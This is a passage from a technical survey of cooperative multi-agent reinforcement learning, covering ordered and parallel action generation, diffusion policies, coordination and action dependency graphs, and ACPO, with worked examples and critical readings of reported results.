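Ding and colleagues' method, SeqComm, lets the agents choose a new order at every time step. Each agent has a learned model of the environment that predicts the next observations and reward. The agents first exchange summaries of their observations. Each agent then simulates several orders in which it goes first, running each over several future steps, and averages the predicted rewards. The agent with the highest average goes first. The others repeat the procedure for second place, and so on.

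The search resembles the one Bhattacharya and colleagues used for their repair robots, but SeqComm's agents run their simulations in a learned model. Once an agent has its place in the order, it chooses an action and sends it to those still waiting. The agents exchange their summaries only once. Each later message carries just one number or one action, but there are n − 1 later rounds.

Ding and colleagues prove that turn-by-turn updates improve the team's return whatever order the agents choose, if each update uses an idealised trust-region method. The proof doesn't show that the chosen order is good, and if the model of the environment is poor, that order can be little better than a random one.

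They tested SeqComm on four StarCraft maps and on three two-dimensional tasks, in which agents capture prey, occupy landmarks, or try to occupy landmarks while defenders push them away. To make communication more important, they hid teammates from view and cut the units' sight range from 9 to 2. SeqComm did better than the same method with a fixed or random order in every task. Even those two versions usually beat TarMAC, whose agents exchange observations but not actions. In two of the two-dimensional tasks, agents did best when they communicated with only their two nearest neighbours rather than all four teammates.

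Because the extra messages take time, Ding and colleagues recommend SeqComm mainly for tasks that allow minutes, hours or days per decision, such as managing a power grid, a warehouse's stock or a shipping fleet.

### Choosing in parallel and settling conflicts

Even if the agents exchange no messages, a sequential policy has to generate their n actions one after another. If one pass through the decoder takes 2 milliseconds, 10 agents need 20 milliseconds per time step and 100 agents need 200. Parallel hardware can't remove this delay, because each pass needs the result of the one before.

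*Parallel AutoRegressive Models for Multi-Agent Combinatorial Optimization* (Berto, Hua and colleagues, 2024) presents PARCO, a method for planning problems such as delivery routes and factory schedules. For delivery routes, PARCO builds the plan step by step, but at each step it chooses the next stop for every vehicle at once instead of one vehicle at a time. Before each choice, attention layers add information about the other vehicles' positions and remaining capacity to each vehicle's network input. If two vehicles pick the same customer, the one with the higher learned priority goes there, and the other stays where it is for that step.

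If no conflicts occur, PARCO reduces the number of steps from the sum of the route lengths to the length of the longest route. For three vehicles that need 10, 12 and 15 stops, PARCO takes 15 steps, while a method that adds one stop at a time takes 37. Berto and colleagues report that PARCO finds better solutions than earlier learned methods on both routing and scheduling problems, constructs them faster and takes less time to train.

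PARCO can easily settle conflicts because they are simple to detect and waiting is safe. Neither condition holds in the climbing game. No rule forbids the pair (a0, b1), and the agents learn of its penalty of 30 only after they play it. PARCO's vehicles also choose independently within each step, so they can't randomise over several good combinations without sometimes choosing actions from different ones. In a long route, such a mistake usually adds one step of waiting.

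### Diffusion policies

*Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (Ma, Nabati and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy that generates a joint action without a fixed order. Every agent's action starts hidden. At each step, a transformer predicts all the hidden actions from the state and the actions already revealed, and the policy reveals a random subset of these predictions. All the actions are revealed after a set number of steps.

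This design lies between independent and sequential policies. With a single step, the policy reveals all the actions at once, so the agents choose independently. If it revealed exactly one action per step, it would be a sequential policy with a random order. Using fewer steps saves time, but actions revealed in the same step can't depend on each other.

In the game that rewards different actions, suppose a diffusion policy tries to play each winning pair half the time and reveals the two actions over two steps. If each action is equally likely to appear in either step, both appear in the same step half the time. They then match half the time, so the team fails in a quarter of all rounds. A sequential policy never fails. The diffusion policy can also avoid failure by always playing the same winning pair.

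To improve the policy, Ma and colleagues first define a target that makes good joint actions more likely:

π_target(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) · e^(A(s, a)/λ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and λ controls how strongly the target favours high advantages. At λ = 1, the target multiplies the weight of a joint action with an advantage of 1 by about 2.7, relative to one with an advantage of 0. Computing the target exactly would require summing over all joint actions, so the method uses samples. The forward KL version draws joint actions from the old policy, gives more weight to those with high advantages, and trains the network to reconstruct them. The reverse KL version applies PPO-style clipping to each step that reveals actions.

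The table gives win rates in Google Research Football, averaged over 20 runs. Most methods trained for a billion steps in the full 11-a-side game, and the last row shows results after 100 million steps.

| | Sequential baseline | MAT | MAPPO | Diffusion, reverse KL | Diffusion, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three against one | 74.1% | 91.8% | 92.6% | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| Hard counterattack | 35.2% | 87.1% | 64.2% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
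| Corner | 0% | 94.6% | 54.7% | 97.1% | 94.1% |
| Five against five | 72.5% | 92.9% | 94.8% | 99.1% | 97.9% |
| Eleven against eleven | 33.1% | 91.3% | 53.9% | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| Eleven against eleven, short training | 0% | 10.2% | 4.8% | 0% | 68.5% |

MAT also generates actions in order and did far better than the sequential baseline, so the baseline's weak results don't show that generating actions in order is a mistake. Ma and colleagues suggest that MAT benefits from training on random orders, which their baseline lacked. This conflicts with the PMAT tests, where random orders hurt. The two comparisons used different tasks and amounts of training, and neither isolates the reason. The baseline's results also varied a lot between runs. Comparing diffusion with MAT is more informative. In the full game, diffusion led MAT by seven to eight percentage points after long training, and by much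 more after short training with forward KL.

The evidence for faster generation comes from tasks other than football, because the diffusion policy in football used as many steps as there were players. The method did well at generating 200-letter DNA sequences with far fewer than 200 steps. In Atari games, where a single agent planned 32 moves at a time, four or eight steps were enough for good results once the policy excluded its least likely choices. Training on the DNA task took 97 minutes and 10.6 gigabytes of memory, compared with 268 minutes and 66.4 gigabytes for DRAKES, but DRAKES also trains a diffusion model rather than a sequential policy.

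### Turn-by-turn training for teams of language models

*SAT* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies turn-by-turn updates like HAPPO's to small language models that solve problems as a team. The method, Sequential Agent Tuning, has no coordinator and assigns no roles. In each stage, the team makes several complete attempts at every training problem. SAT then updates one model at a time, raising the probability of attempts that did better than the others on the same problem. Each update accounts for the earlier models' changes, and a limit δᵢ on the KL divergence restricts how far model i can move. As in HAPPO, the order applies to the updates, while the models' policies stay independent.

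Xie and colleagues present this as a guarantee of steady improvement. Their bound on the change in the team's return J over one stage is

J(new) − J(old) ≥ Σ Lᵢ − (2γ A_max / (1 − γ)²) Σ √(δᵢ/2) − Σ ζᵢ / (1 − γ)

Here Lᵢ is the gain from model i's update if the team kept visiting the same states as before. The second term is a penalty for the change in the states the team reaches after the update, and A_max is the largest possible size of an advantage. The third term covers errors ζᵢ in the estimated advantages. A fuller version of the bound also subtracts a term for the limited number of samples.

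The bound can't guarantee an improvement at the discount factors researchers normally use. With accurate advantages, Lᵢ is at most A_max √(2δᵢ) / (1 − γ). The penalty for the same update is γ/(1 − γ) times that maximum, and this factor exceeds 1 whenever γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.95 the factor is 19, so if the largest possible gain from an update were one point, the penalty would be 19 points and the bound would only rule out a loss of more than 18 points.

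Smaller updates don't help, because the gain and the penalty in SAT's bound both shrink with √δ. In standard trust-region theory, the penalty is proportional to δ itself. Making δ 100 times smaller then cuts the possible gain by a factor of 10 but the penalty by a factor of 100, so a small enough update in the right direction is sure to help.

The algorithm also departs from the assumptions of the proof. The proof assumes that each update is evaluated on new attempts by the partly updated team, but SAT collects attempts once per stage and reweights them. It caps the weights to keep them stable, which introduces a bias of unknown size into ζᵢ. The proof also requires every state to meet the KL limit, while SAT checks only that most sampled states do. Xie and colleagues report that steady improvement failed at rates of 2.5 to 4.7% in the first stage of the experiments, so the updates usually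 worked despite the weak guarantee.

The main comparison with a larger model is unreliable. Xie and colleagues report that a team of three 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models beat a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 on AIME, a US mathematics competition. In their results table, the team scored 86.3% on the 2024 problems and 76.7% on the 2025 problems, while the large model scored 81.4% and 72.9%. But in the text, they report 70.3% and 63.4% for the Qwen3 team and attribute the higher scores to a team of Llama models. The lower scores match the Qwen3 team's average in a later test, which was 56.5 over both AIME sets and a reasoning benchmark. With the higher scores, that average would be 69.4. The Qwen3 team therefore probably did worse than the large model, and about as well as three 8-billion-parameter models that debated their answers, which scored 68.7% and 59.1%.

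SAT also lets a team replace one model without restarting training. The new model first blends its probabilities with the old model's to keep its behaviour within the KL limit, and then the team continues training. Replacing two of the three Qwen3 models with 8-billion-parameter versions raised the average from 56.5 to 66.9, about the same as training the mixed team from scratch. Replacing all three raised it to 70.4. But replacing one with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lowered the average from 56.5 to 55.9, even though the new model had twice as many parameters as the old one.

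## Action dependency graphs and which predecessors an agent needs to see

In most sequential policies, each agent sees every earlier choice. With ten agents and five actions each, the last agent faces almost two million combinations of earlier actions in every state, although most of the differences between them may not affect its best action. The best setting for a traffic light, for example, depends mainly on the lights at nearby junctions. Ding, Tang and Jing (2025) worked out in *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* which predecessors an agent can ignore without preventing the team from reaching its optimum. Their answer builds on coordination graphs, which record the pairs of agents whose actions jointly affect the value.

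### Values for pairs of agents

Guestrin, Koller and Parr (2001), in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, used coordination graphs to plan for teams. Each agent is a node, and an edge joins two agents that have to take each other's actions into account. In the most common version, the team's value is a sum with one term per edge:

Q(s, a) = Σ Qᵢⱼ(s, aᵢ, aⱼ), summed over all edges (i, j)

A value that depends on only one agent's action can be added to the value of any edge that includes that agent. If the graph has no edges, only these single-agent values remain, as in VDN.

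Each term can hold a full payoff table for two agents, so a single edge can represent the climbing game exactly. That game illustrates relative overgeneralisation, which *Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, 2020) gives as a reason to go beyond separate scores for each agent.

Pairwise terms can't represent every reward that depends on three agents. Suppose three agents each choose between two actions, and together they earn 1 if they all play action 1 and 0 otherwise. Add the values of the four joint actions in which an odd number of agents play action 1, and subtract the values of the other four. Any sum of pairwise terms gives 0, because each term depends on only two agents, so its value is added for one of the third agent's actions and subtracted for the other. The actual rewards give 1. The StarCraft battle in which three Hydralisks must all shoot the Baneling first has a reward of this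 kind.

When the graph fits, it saves a lot of memory and experience. Suppose ten agents with five actions each stand in a line, and each shares an edge only with its neighbors. The team needs 9 tables of 25 entries, or 225 numbers per state, instead of the 9,765,625 in a full table of joint actions. If the game has one state and no noise, 185 well-chosen trials are enough to determine the value of every joint action, compared with 41 if that value is a sum of separate scores for each agent.

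### Finding the best joint action by elimination

Guestrin and colleagues find the best joint action with variable elimination, which removes one agent at a time from the problem. On the line of ten agents it works like this:

1. Agent 10 shares an edge only with agent 9. For each of agent 9's five actions, it finds its own best reply and records the reply's value. This takes 25 comparisons and leaves a list of five values.
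2. Agent 9 adds this list to the table it shares with agent 8. It then finds its best reply to each of agent 8's actions, taking into account how agent 10 will respond.
3. Agents 8 to 2 do the same in turn.
4. Agent 1 picks the best action from the last list of five values. Agent 2 looks up its recorded reply to that action, agent 3 looks up its reply to agent 2, and so on to agent 10.

The whole procedure makes 9 · 25 + 5 = 230 comparisons and finds the exact maximum.

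Elimination requires more computation when the graph has loops. In an example from Guestrin and colleagues, four agents form a ring, and agent 4 shares edges with agents 2 and 3. Agent 4's best reply therefore depends on both of their actions. If each agent has five actions, eliminating agent 4 requires comparing 125 combinations and leaves a table of 25 values for agents 2 and 3. These two agents now have to coordinate, even though they had no edge between them originally.

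The width of a graph, for a given elimination order, is the largest number of remaining agents that any agent's reply depends on when it is eliminated. If each agent has k actions, an agent whose reply depends on w others has to compare k^(w+1) combinations, so this number grows exponentially with the width. A line eliminated from one end has width 1, and a ring has width 2. If all ten agents share edges with one another, the first one eliminated depends on the other nine, and the search covers all k^10 joint actions.

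A graph can have a large width even if each agent has only a few edges. A 10-by-10 grid of agents with five actions each has 180 edges, so its tables hold 4,500 numbers. But its width is at least 10 in every elimination order, so elimination has to compare at least 5^11, or about 49 million, combinations of actions for some agent.

The width also depends on the order in which agents are eliminated. In a star, one central agent shares an edge with each of nine others. Eliminating the outer agents first gives a width of 1, because each depends only on the centre, whereas eliminating the centre first makes its reply depend on all nine. *Exploiting Anonymity in Approximate Linear Programming* (2015) notes that finding the best order is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every graph, but that simple rules work well in practice. *Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* (2023)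 uses one such rule, sorting the agents by their number of edges.

### Max-plus, an approximate search

A graph that connects every pair of agents takes little memory to store, but finding the best joint action on it can take a lot of computation. For ten agents with five actions each, the graph has 45 tables containing 1,125 numbers in total, and 761 noise-free trials would be enough to determine the value of every joint action in a game with one state. *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs* (2021) shows that even finding a joint action within a certain factor of the best is NP-hard on such graphs. On graphs without loops, finding the best joint action takes only polynomial time.

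For graphs with large widths, researchers often use max-plus, also called max-sum. Neighbouring agents repeatedly exchange messages about how much each of the receiver's actions would be worth. Agent i's message to agent j is

mᵢⱼ(aⱼ) = max [ Qᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) + Σ mₕᵢ(aᵢ) ]

where the maximum runs over agent i's actions and the sum over messages from its other neighbours h. After several rounds, each agent takes the action with the highest total over its incoming messages.

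One message takes k² = 25 comparisons, so a round on the 10-by-10 grid takes 9,000. On a graph without loops, the messages stop changing after enough rounds and give the best joint action exactly, provided there is only one. In a loop, information that an agent has sent can come back to it and be counted twice. The messages may then keep changing or lead to a worse joint action.

Deep Coordination Graphs (DCG) learns the pairwise terms with neural networks. By default, it connects every pair of agents and uses max-plus to choose their actions.

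Both elimination and max-plus have to solve the graph again at every time step. If the agents don't all have the same information, this requires many messages. Zhang and Lesser, in *Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication*, consider this much communication impractical for most applications with limited bandwidth.

### Learning to manage a computer network

In *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr (2002) showed how a team can learn the terms of the sum from experience. In their version of Q-learning, elimination finds the best next joint action, and the team calculates one shared error, r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a). Each agent uses this error to adjust its own part of the sum, without needing to know how the other agents represent theirs.

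Their experiments used a different algorithm, least-squares policy iteration, which can reuse the same stored experience as the policy changes. The task was to manage a computer network with one agent per machine. At each step, an agent either leaves its machine running or reboots it, which repairs the machine but loses the current job. Each completed job earns a reward of 1. A dead machine makes its neighbours more likely to fail.

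A network of 15 machines has about 206 trillion states and 32,768 joint actions. The team learned a good policy for it from about 9,000 samples, or 600 per machine, and the number of samples grew only in proportion to the number of machines. The results were close to the theoretical maximum on both types of network tested, and comparable to those of a planner that knew exactly how the network behaved. However, Guestrin and colleagues used that same knowledge to design the features from which the learner built its values. The experiment therefore shows that a team can learn quickly when the structure is known, but not that it can discover the structure.

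The same work describes a random policy that favours joint actions with high values. The team runs a form of elimination that adds up probabilities instead of taking maxima, and then the agents draw their actions in order. In the ring of four, agent 4 needs to see only the actions of agents 2 and 3. This policy is already sequential and lets an agent ignore some of its predecessors, but the team has to run elimination in every state to use it.

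### Which predecessors matter

Ding and colleagues let the agents learn their replies directly, so the team doesn't have to solve a graph while it acts. An action dependency graph has an arrow from agent j to agent i if agent i sees agent j's action before choosing its own. The arrows can't form a loop, because then each agent in the loop would wait for another to act. With no arrows the policies are independent, and with every possible arrow each agent sees all its predecessors.

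Their theorem is about policies that are locally optimal for such a graph. In every state, and for every combination of actions that an agent might see, the agent's reply must be the best one while the others keep their policies. This includes combinations that the other agents never actually play. If the agents are numbered in the order in which they choose, a locally optimal policy is a team optimum when

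N_d(i) = N_c({i, …, n}) for every agent i

N_d(i) is the set of agents whose actions agent i sees. N_c({i, …, n}) is the set of agents outside {i, …, n} that share a coordination edge with an agent inside it. Agent i must see the actions of every agent in N_c({i, …, n}), which are the predecessors that share an edge with agent i or any of its successors.

On the line of ten agents, each agent needs to see only the action of the agent just before it. Its policy then has to cover five possible actions by that agent. The tables for all ten agents together hold 230 values per state, compared with 12,207,030 for the full action tree.

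The proof works backwards from the last agent. For any agent i, the condition makes it possible to split the team's value into two parts:

Q(s, a) = F(s, what agent i sees, aᵢ, …, aₙ) + G(s, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

Agent i and its successors affect only F. The predecessors' actions that agent i can't see affect only G, so they don't change which reply is best. The last agent's locally optimal reply is therefore best whatever its predecessors did. The agent before it can rely on that reply, so its own choice is best for the last two agents together. Repeating the argument back to agent 1 shows that in every state the team plays the best joint action according to its own values. Such a policy can't be improved in any state, so it is a team optimum.

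The theorem requires the policy's joint action values to be an exact sum over the edges. Ding and colleagues prove that this holds if both the rewards and the transition probabilities are such sums. The requirement for transitions is strict. When two robots move independently, for example, the probabilities of their new positions multiply instead of adding. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that many problems don't fit a coordination graph perfectly, in which case the sum is only an approximation. If the sum differs from the optimal values by at most δ, a team that always plays the sum's best joint action loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ), or 40δ at γ = 0.95.

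To find a locally optimal policy, Ding and colleagues extend Bertsekas's one-at-a-time policy iteration so that each agent learns which action to take for every combination of actions it might see. If the condition holds and no two actions ever tie for best, the method reaches a team optimum after finitely many rounds.

### A line of three agents

Ding and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three agents in a line, each choosing action 0 or 1. The team earns 2 if all three play 0 and 1.2 if all three play 1. Suppose each neighbouring pair earns 1 when both play 0, 0.6 when both play 1, and nothing when they differ.

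Independent agents can get stuck at a team reward of 1.2, because the reward falls to 0.6 if an agent at one end switches from action 1 to action 0 alone, and to zero if the middle agent switches alone.

With the arrows 1→2→3, the agents find the team optimum. Agent 3's best reply is to copy agent 2, and agent 2's best reply is then to copy agent 1. If agent 1 plays 0, the others follow and the team earns 2, so agent 1 prefers 0 to 1.

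With the arrows 1→2←3, the team can keep earning 1.2. Agents 1 and 3 both play 1, and agent 2 plays 1 if it sees two 1s and 0 otherwise, which is its best reply to all four combinations of their actions. If agent 1 switches to 0, agent 2 also switches but agent 3 doesn't, so the team earns only 1. The team also earns 1 if agent 3 switches and agent 1 doesn't.

This second graph has as many arrows as the first, but it violates the condition. Agents 1 and 3 share no payoff, but each shares one with agent 2, which chooses after them, so agent 3 must see agent 1's action. With that extra arrow, agent 3 would switch to 0 when agent 1 does, and the team would earn 2.

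### How much the condition saves

The saving depends on the order in which the agents choose. If the centre of a ten-agent star chooses first, the other nine need to see only the centre's action, which takes nine arrows. They can all choose at the same time, so the team needs two rounds instead of ten. If the centre chooses last, every agent must see all its predecessors, which takes 45 arrows. Finding the best order is again NP-complete. Ding and colleagues use a greedy rule that fills the places from last to first, each time picking the agent that would need to see the fewest predecessors.

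Even the best order can require more information than elimination does. Suppose seven agents are arranged as one central agent with three arms of two agents each. Elimination can start from the outer ends, so it never needs a table for more than an agent and one neighbour. Under the condition, every order makes at least one agent see two predecessors.

One of the best orders starts at the outer end of the first arm, moves in to the centre, then goes out along the second arm and finally along the third. The outer agent of the second arm has to see the actions of both its neighbour and the centre. It needs to see the centre's action, even though its own payoff doesn't depend on it, because the third arm hasn't chosen yet and that arm's inner agent shares a payoff with the centre.

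The outer agent doesn't need that extra information. Suppose the centre chooses first, and each other agent sees only the action of its neighbour nearer the centre. An outer agent's best reply depends only on its inner neighbour. An inner agent knows the centre's action and can rely on the outer agent's reply, so it makes the best choice for its arm. The centre then compares the total value of all three arms for each of its actions and finds the team optimum, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

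| Seven agents, five actions each | Most predecessors any agent sees | Values per state |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent sees all its predecessors | 6 | 97,655 |
| Ding and colleagues' condition, best order | 2 | 255 |
| Each agent sees its neighbour nearer the centre | 1 | 155 |

The same argument works for any graph without loops. One agent chooses first, and every other agent sees only its neighbour on the path back to that first agent. In a line of ten agents, letting agent 5 choose first also shortens the wait, because the choices can spread in both directions at once and finish in six rounds. For graphs with loops, the argument still works if each agent sees the agents that its reply would depend on during elimination.

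In graph theory, the number of predecessors that the condition requires under the best order is the pathwidth, and the corresponding number for elimination is the treewidth. The pathwidth is always at least as large as the treewidth, but on graphs without loops it grows slowly with the number of agents. In such a graph, the condition requires an agent to see three predecessors only if there are at least 22 agents, and four only if there are at least 67.

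Grids are harder for both approaches. For nine agents in a 3-by-3 grid, Ding and colleagues' graph has 20 of the 36 possible arrows, and no agent sees more than three predecessors. In a 10-by-10 grid, at least one agent has to see ten or more predecessors, so an exact table of its replies would again be very large.

### Payoff games, traffic lights and StarCraft

Ding and colleagues first tested the theory on one-state games with five actions per agent, using graphs shaped like a star, a ring, a tree and a mesh. They designed the payoffs to create several equilibria. In the five-agent ring, for example, the team earns 5 if everyone plays action 0, and no agent can gain by switching alone, but the best joint action earns 14.1. Policies using either the sparse graph or the graph containing every arrow reached the team optimum, while independent policies often stopped at a worse equilibrium.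 Each learning step was faster with the sparse graph than with every arrow.

The other two tests used neural networks and ten training runs per method. In the traffic test, nine lights controlled a 3-by-3 road network, and each observed only its own junction. Ding and colleagues added action dependencies to QMIX and MAPPO. Policies using either the sparse or the full graph learned faster than independent policies, but their final results were only slightly better. They suggest that the lights observed too little of the network to use one another's actions well. DCG had difficulty converging in this task.

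The StarCraft test used the map MMM2, where ten units fight twelve. Adding the sparse graph to plain QMIX improved its performance, but adding the full graph, with every arrow, made it worse. Ding and colleagues suggest that the full graph needs more training data because later agents must learn from many more combinations of earlier actions.

The theorem doesn't explain the sparse graph's success on this map. Ding and colleagues made up the coordination graph because they had no way to tell which units' actions interact. The graph links the first nine units in the same 3-by-3 pattern as the traffic lights and connects the tenth to three of them. The units also see only part of the battlefield. The result is better evidence that agents learn more easily from a few extra inputs than from many.

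The QMIX version with a dependency graph can also miss the joint action with the highest team value. The agents choose in order, each taking the action with its highest score given the actions it sees. In plain QMIX, this finds the highest team value because each action affects only one score. With a dependency graph, an agent's action also changes the scores of the agents that see it, so agent 1's highest-scoring action can lead to low scores for its successors. SADN's sum of advantages has the same problem.

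The test also does not show that seeing every predecessor is generally a disadvantage on MMM2. The Multi-Agent Transformer, whose agents see all earlier actions, beat QMIX on this map in Wen and colleagues' comparison.

DCG with every edge performed about as well as QMIX with every arrow, while DCG with the made-up sparse graph did worse. Ding and colleagues attribute the drop to max-plus becoming less accurate with fewer edges. But removing edges also limits which values DCG can represent, so the sparse version may have done worse because the made-up graph left out pairs of units that needed to coordinate.

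### Why an equilibrium may not be enough

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Context-Aware Bayesian Network Actor-Critic Methods for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had already studied policies with arbitrary arrows between agents, which they call Bayesian-network policies. They proved that tabular policy-gradient learning with exact gradients reaches a Nash equilibrium for any fixed graph, provided that each agent's policy converges. If the graph has every possible arrow, learning reaches a team optimum, but only under the extra assumption that every combination of actions an agent might see keeps a positive probability.

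The three-agent line shows why this assumption matters. Suppose the arrows are 1→2→3, agent 1 plays 1, and agents 2 and 3 play 1 whatever they see. If agent 1 switches to 0, the team's reward drops from 1.2 to 0.6. Agent 2 would do better to play 0 when agent 1 plays 0, but changing that response has no effect while agent 1 never plays 0. The policies are therefore an equilibrium with a reward of 1.2, even though the graph meets Ding and colleagues' condition.

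Local optimality rules this out because it requires a best reply even to actions that never occur. *Sparse Action-Dependent Policy Iteration under Coordination Structures* (Ding, Tang and Jing, 2026) describes it as a refined equilibrium stronger than a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists make a similar distinction when they require players to respond well even in parts of a game they don't expect to reach. A gradient method can miss such replies because, in Chen and Zhang's formula, the learning signal for a reply is proportional to how often the agent sees the actions it responds to. Policy iteration avoids this problem by updating every reply in every round, but it needs the exact values.

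*Correlated Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Subteams* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that keeps the agents from abandoning any action completely. For any fixed graph, it bounds the number of updates gradient learning needs to approach an equilibrium. Halving the largest gain still available to any one agent takes about four times as many updates.

They also proved a stronger result for teams divided into K separate subteams. Each agent sees its predecessors in its own subteam and nobody outside it. If the rewards and transition probabilities are nearly a sum of one part per subteam, the policy's loss compared with the team optimum is at most

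ε + 2K [ e_r/(1 − γ) + γ |S| e_P/(1 − γ)² ]

Here ε shrinks with more training, |S| is the number of states, and e_r and e_P are the largest errors in splitting up the rewards and transition probabilities. A line of agents doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because it has no separate groups in which everyone is connected.

The bound is useful only when transitions split almost perfectly. In an example with two subteams, 32 states, rewards between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.95, no return can exceed 20. A reward error of 0.01 adds 0.8 to the bound on the loss, but a transition error of 0.001 adds 48.6, which is more than the maximum return.

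Chen and colleagues tested the idea on a game in which agents earn more when their positions match. With five agents, the best results came from connecting all of them and from connecting four while leaving one on its own. Splitting them into groups of two and three came next, followed by independent policies. The estimated transition error for the group of four plus a single agent was 0.34, too large for the bound to guarantee anything here, but smaller errors went with better results. This pattern did not hold with three agents, where a pair plus a single agent did slightly worse than independent policies.

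### Keeping the structure in the critic

A team can also use its structure only during training and act with independent policies afterwards. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Syed and Bai, 2025) uses three graphs, which record whose actions affect an agent's next state, whose states it observes, and who affects its reward. The graphs determine which other agents matter for predicting an agent's future rewards, so its critic can leave out the rest without introducing any error.

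Syed and Bai prove that this gives less noisy policy gradients than a critic that uses information from the whole team. They don't prove that learning converges. The method also doesn't remove the poor equilibria that trap independent policies, because the agents never see one another's current actions.

The exact method saves little when effects spread through the whole team. Suppose ten rooms in a row each have a heater, and each controller measures only its own room. Heat passes through shared walls, so a change in room 10 can reach room 5 after five steps. The critic for room 5 therefore needs information about all ten rooms if it looks at least five steps ahead. Syed and Bai suggest looking fewer steps ahead when deciding which agents to include. In their tests with many agents, this approximation learned faster than the exact version.

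### Unknown and changing graphs

When the coordination graph is uncertain, extra edges are safer than missing ones. If a value is a sum over some set of edges, it is also a sum over any larger set, since the added terms can be zero. The theorem therefore still holds with unnecessary edges, although the agents may have to see more predecessors. A missing edge can remove the guarantee.

In many tasks the right graph changes as agents move. Cars that need to coordinate at one moment may be far apart a minute later. *Context-Specific Multiagent Coordination and Planning with Factored MDPs* (Guestrin et al., 2002) handles this with value rules that apply only in certain situations, so elimination may use a different graph at every step. *Context-Aware Sparse Deep Coordination Graphs* (2021) uses changing graphs with deep learning. In *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs*, an imaginary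 coordinator picks a graph in each situation, but only from a class that allows fast exact search, such as graphs without loops.

Chen and Zhang learn the arrows instead. One neural network chooses the order of the agents and another chooses which arrows to keep, so the graph can never contain a loop. Both networks use the agents' observations and train together with the policies. The method can gradually remove arrows during training until none remain, and the agents can then act without messages.

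Chen, Ye and colleagues built the graph by starting with each agent in its own group and repeatedly merging the two groups whose members were closest together on average, until they had used up a fixed number of arrows. They compared it with random graphs that had the same number of arrows, with independent policies and with the full graph.

In a game where 15 predators chase prey, the distance rule used up to 50 of the 105 possible arrows and did best, while the full graph did worst. Random graphs did about as well as independent policies, so both the choice and the number of arrows mattered. In the matching game with five agents, the distance rule used at most four of the ten possible arrows and did about as well as the full graph. In a third task, ten agents had to send messages without colliding. All four methods ended at a similar level, but the distance rule and the full graph learned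 fastest. The rule assumes that nearby agents affect one another most, which may not be true of agents that compete for a distant resource.

Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Graph Policies*, connect the agents' available actions rather than the agents themselves, so a policy can account for which actions conflict or belong together. They prove that these policies can express more joint behaviour than independent policies, and report success rates of 80 to 95% on coordination tasks, compared with 10 to 25% for other methods.

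## Agent-chained policy optimization when predecessors' actions are hidden

Even with a sparse action dependency graph, some agents have to see other agents' choices before they act. Robots without a radio link can't do this, and neither can agents that must all act at the same instant. With *ACPO* (agent-chained policy optimization), each agent instead calculates how likely its predecessors are to take each action, which it can do if all agents see the same state and have copies of their predecessors' policies.

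### Beliefs about earlier choices

Suppose agent 1's policy in state s is left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. Agent 2 runs its copy of that policy on s, gets the same two numbers, and uses them as an extra input to its own policy. Agent 3 calculates agent 1's probabilities first and then agent 2's, and so on down the order. All the agents then draw their actions at the same time.

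Together, these probabilities are an agent's belief about its predecessors. Since each agent draws its action separately, the probability of any combination of earlier actions is a product:

bᵢ(a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁) = φ₁(a₁) · … · φᵢ₋₁(aᵢ₋₁)

Here φⱼ is the list of agent j's action probabilities. If each of ten agents has five actions, the last agent needs only 45 numbers to describe its belief about the 1,953,125 possible combinations of its nine predecessors' actions.

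The method splits each time step into n small steps with a discount of γ^(1/n), as in the sequential transformation. But in its small step, an agent chooses a whole list of probabilities instead of a single action. The values form a chain:

Qᵢ(s, φ₁, …, φᵢ) = γ^(1/n) · Qᵢ₊₁(s, φ₁, …, φᵢ₊₁) for every agent before the last

Qₙ(s, φ₁, …, φₙ) = expected reward + γ^(1/n) · expected value of Q₁ in the next state

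In the first line, φᵢ₊₁ is the next agent's reply to the lists before it. Each agent therefore learns from its successor's value, as in ACE, but this value depends on the predecessors' probabilities instead of their actual actions.

The agents still act independently because every list depends only on the state, so in the game that rewards different actions, they can't play each winning pair half the time. The beliefs matter during learning because they let agent 2 learn how to reply to policies that agent 1 doesn't currently use.

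### A game with three equilibria

*ACPO* illustrates this with a two-agent game.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 5 | −20 | −20 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −20 | 10 | −20 |
| Agent 1 plays C | −20 | −20 | 20 |

Both agents start by playing A with probability 0.6. If they split the remaining probability equally between B and C, the average reward is −5 for A, −14 for B and −12 for C. Both agents therefore shift toward A and end at a reward of 5, whether they update at the same time or take turns. HASPI, a turn-taking method that also rewards randomness, reaches 20 from this start if the bonus for randomness is large, but only 5 if it is small.

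The exact version of ACPO, which uses policy iteration, reaches 20 even if agent 1 starts by always playing A and agent 2 plays A whatever it expects agent 1 to do. In the first round, agent 1 keeps playing A, because B and C would each earn −20. Agent 2 improves its reply to every belief, so it now answers A with A, B with B and C with C. In the second round, A, B and C would earn agent 1 5, 10 and 20 respectively, so it switches to C. Agent 2 can't see this choice, but it can calculate from agent 1's policy that C is certain, so it plays C too.

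### The gradient theorem and its limits

The main theorem in *ACPO* splits the gradient of the team's return J into one term per agent:

∇J = γ^(−(n−1)/n) · Σ E[ ∇ log πᵢ(φᵢ | s, φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁) · Qᵢ(s, φ₁, …, φᵢ) ]

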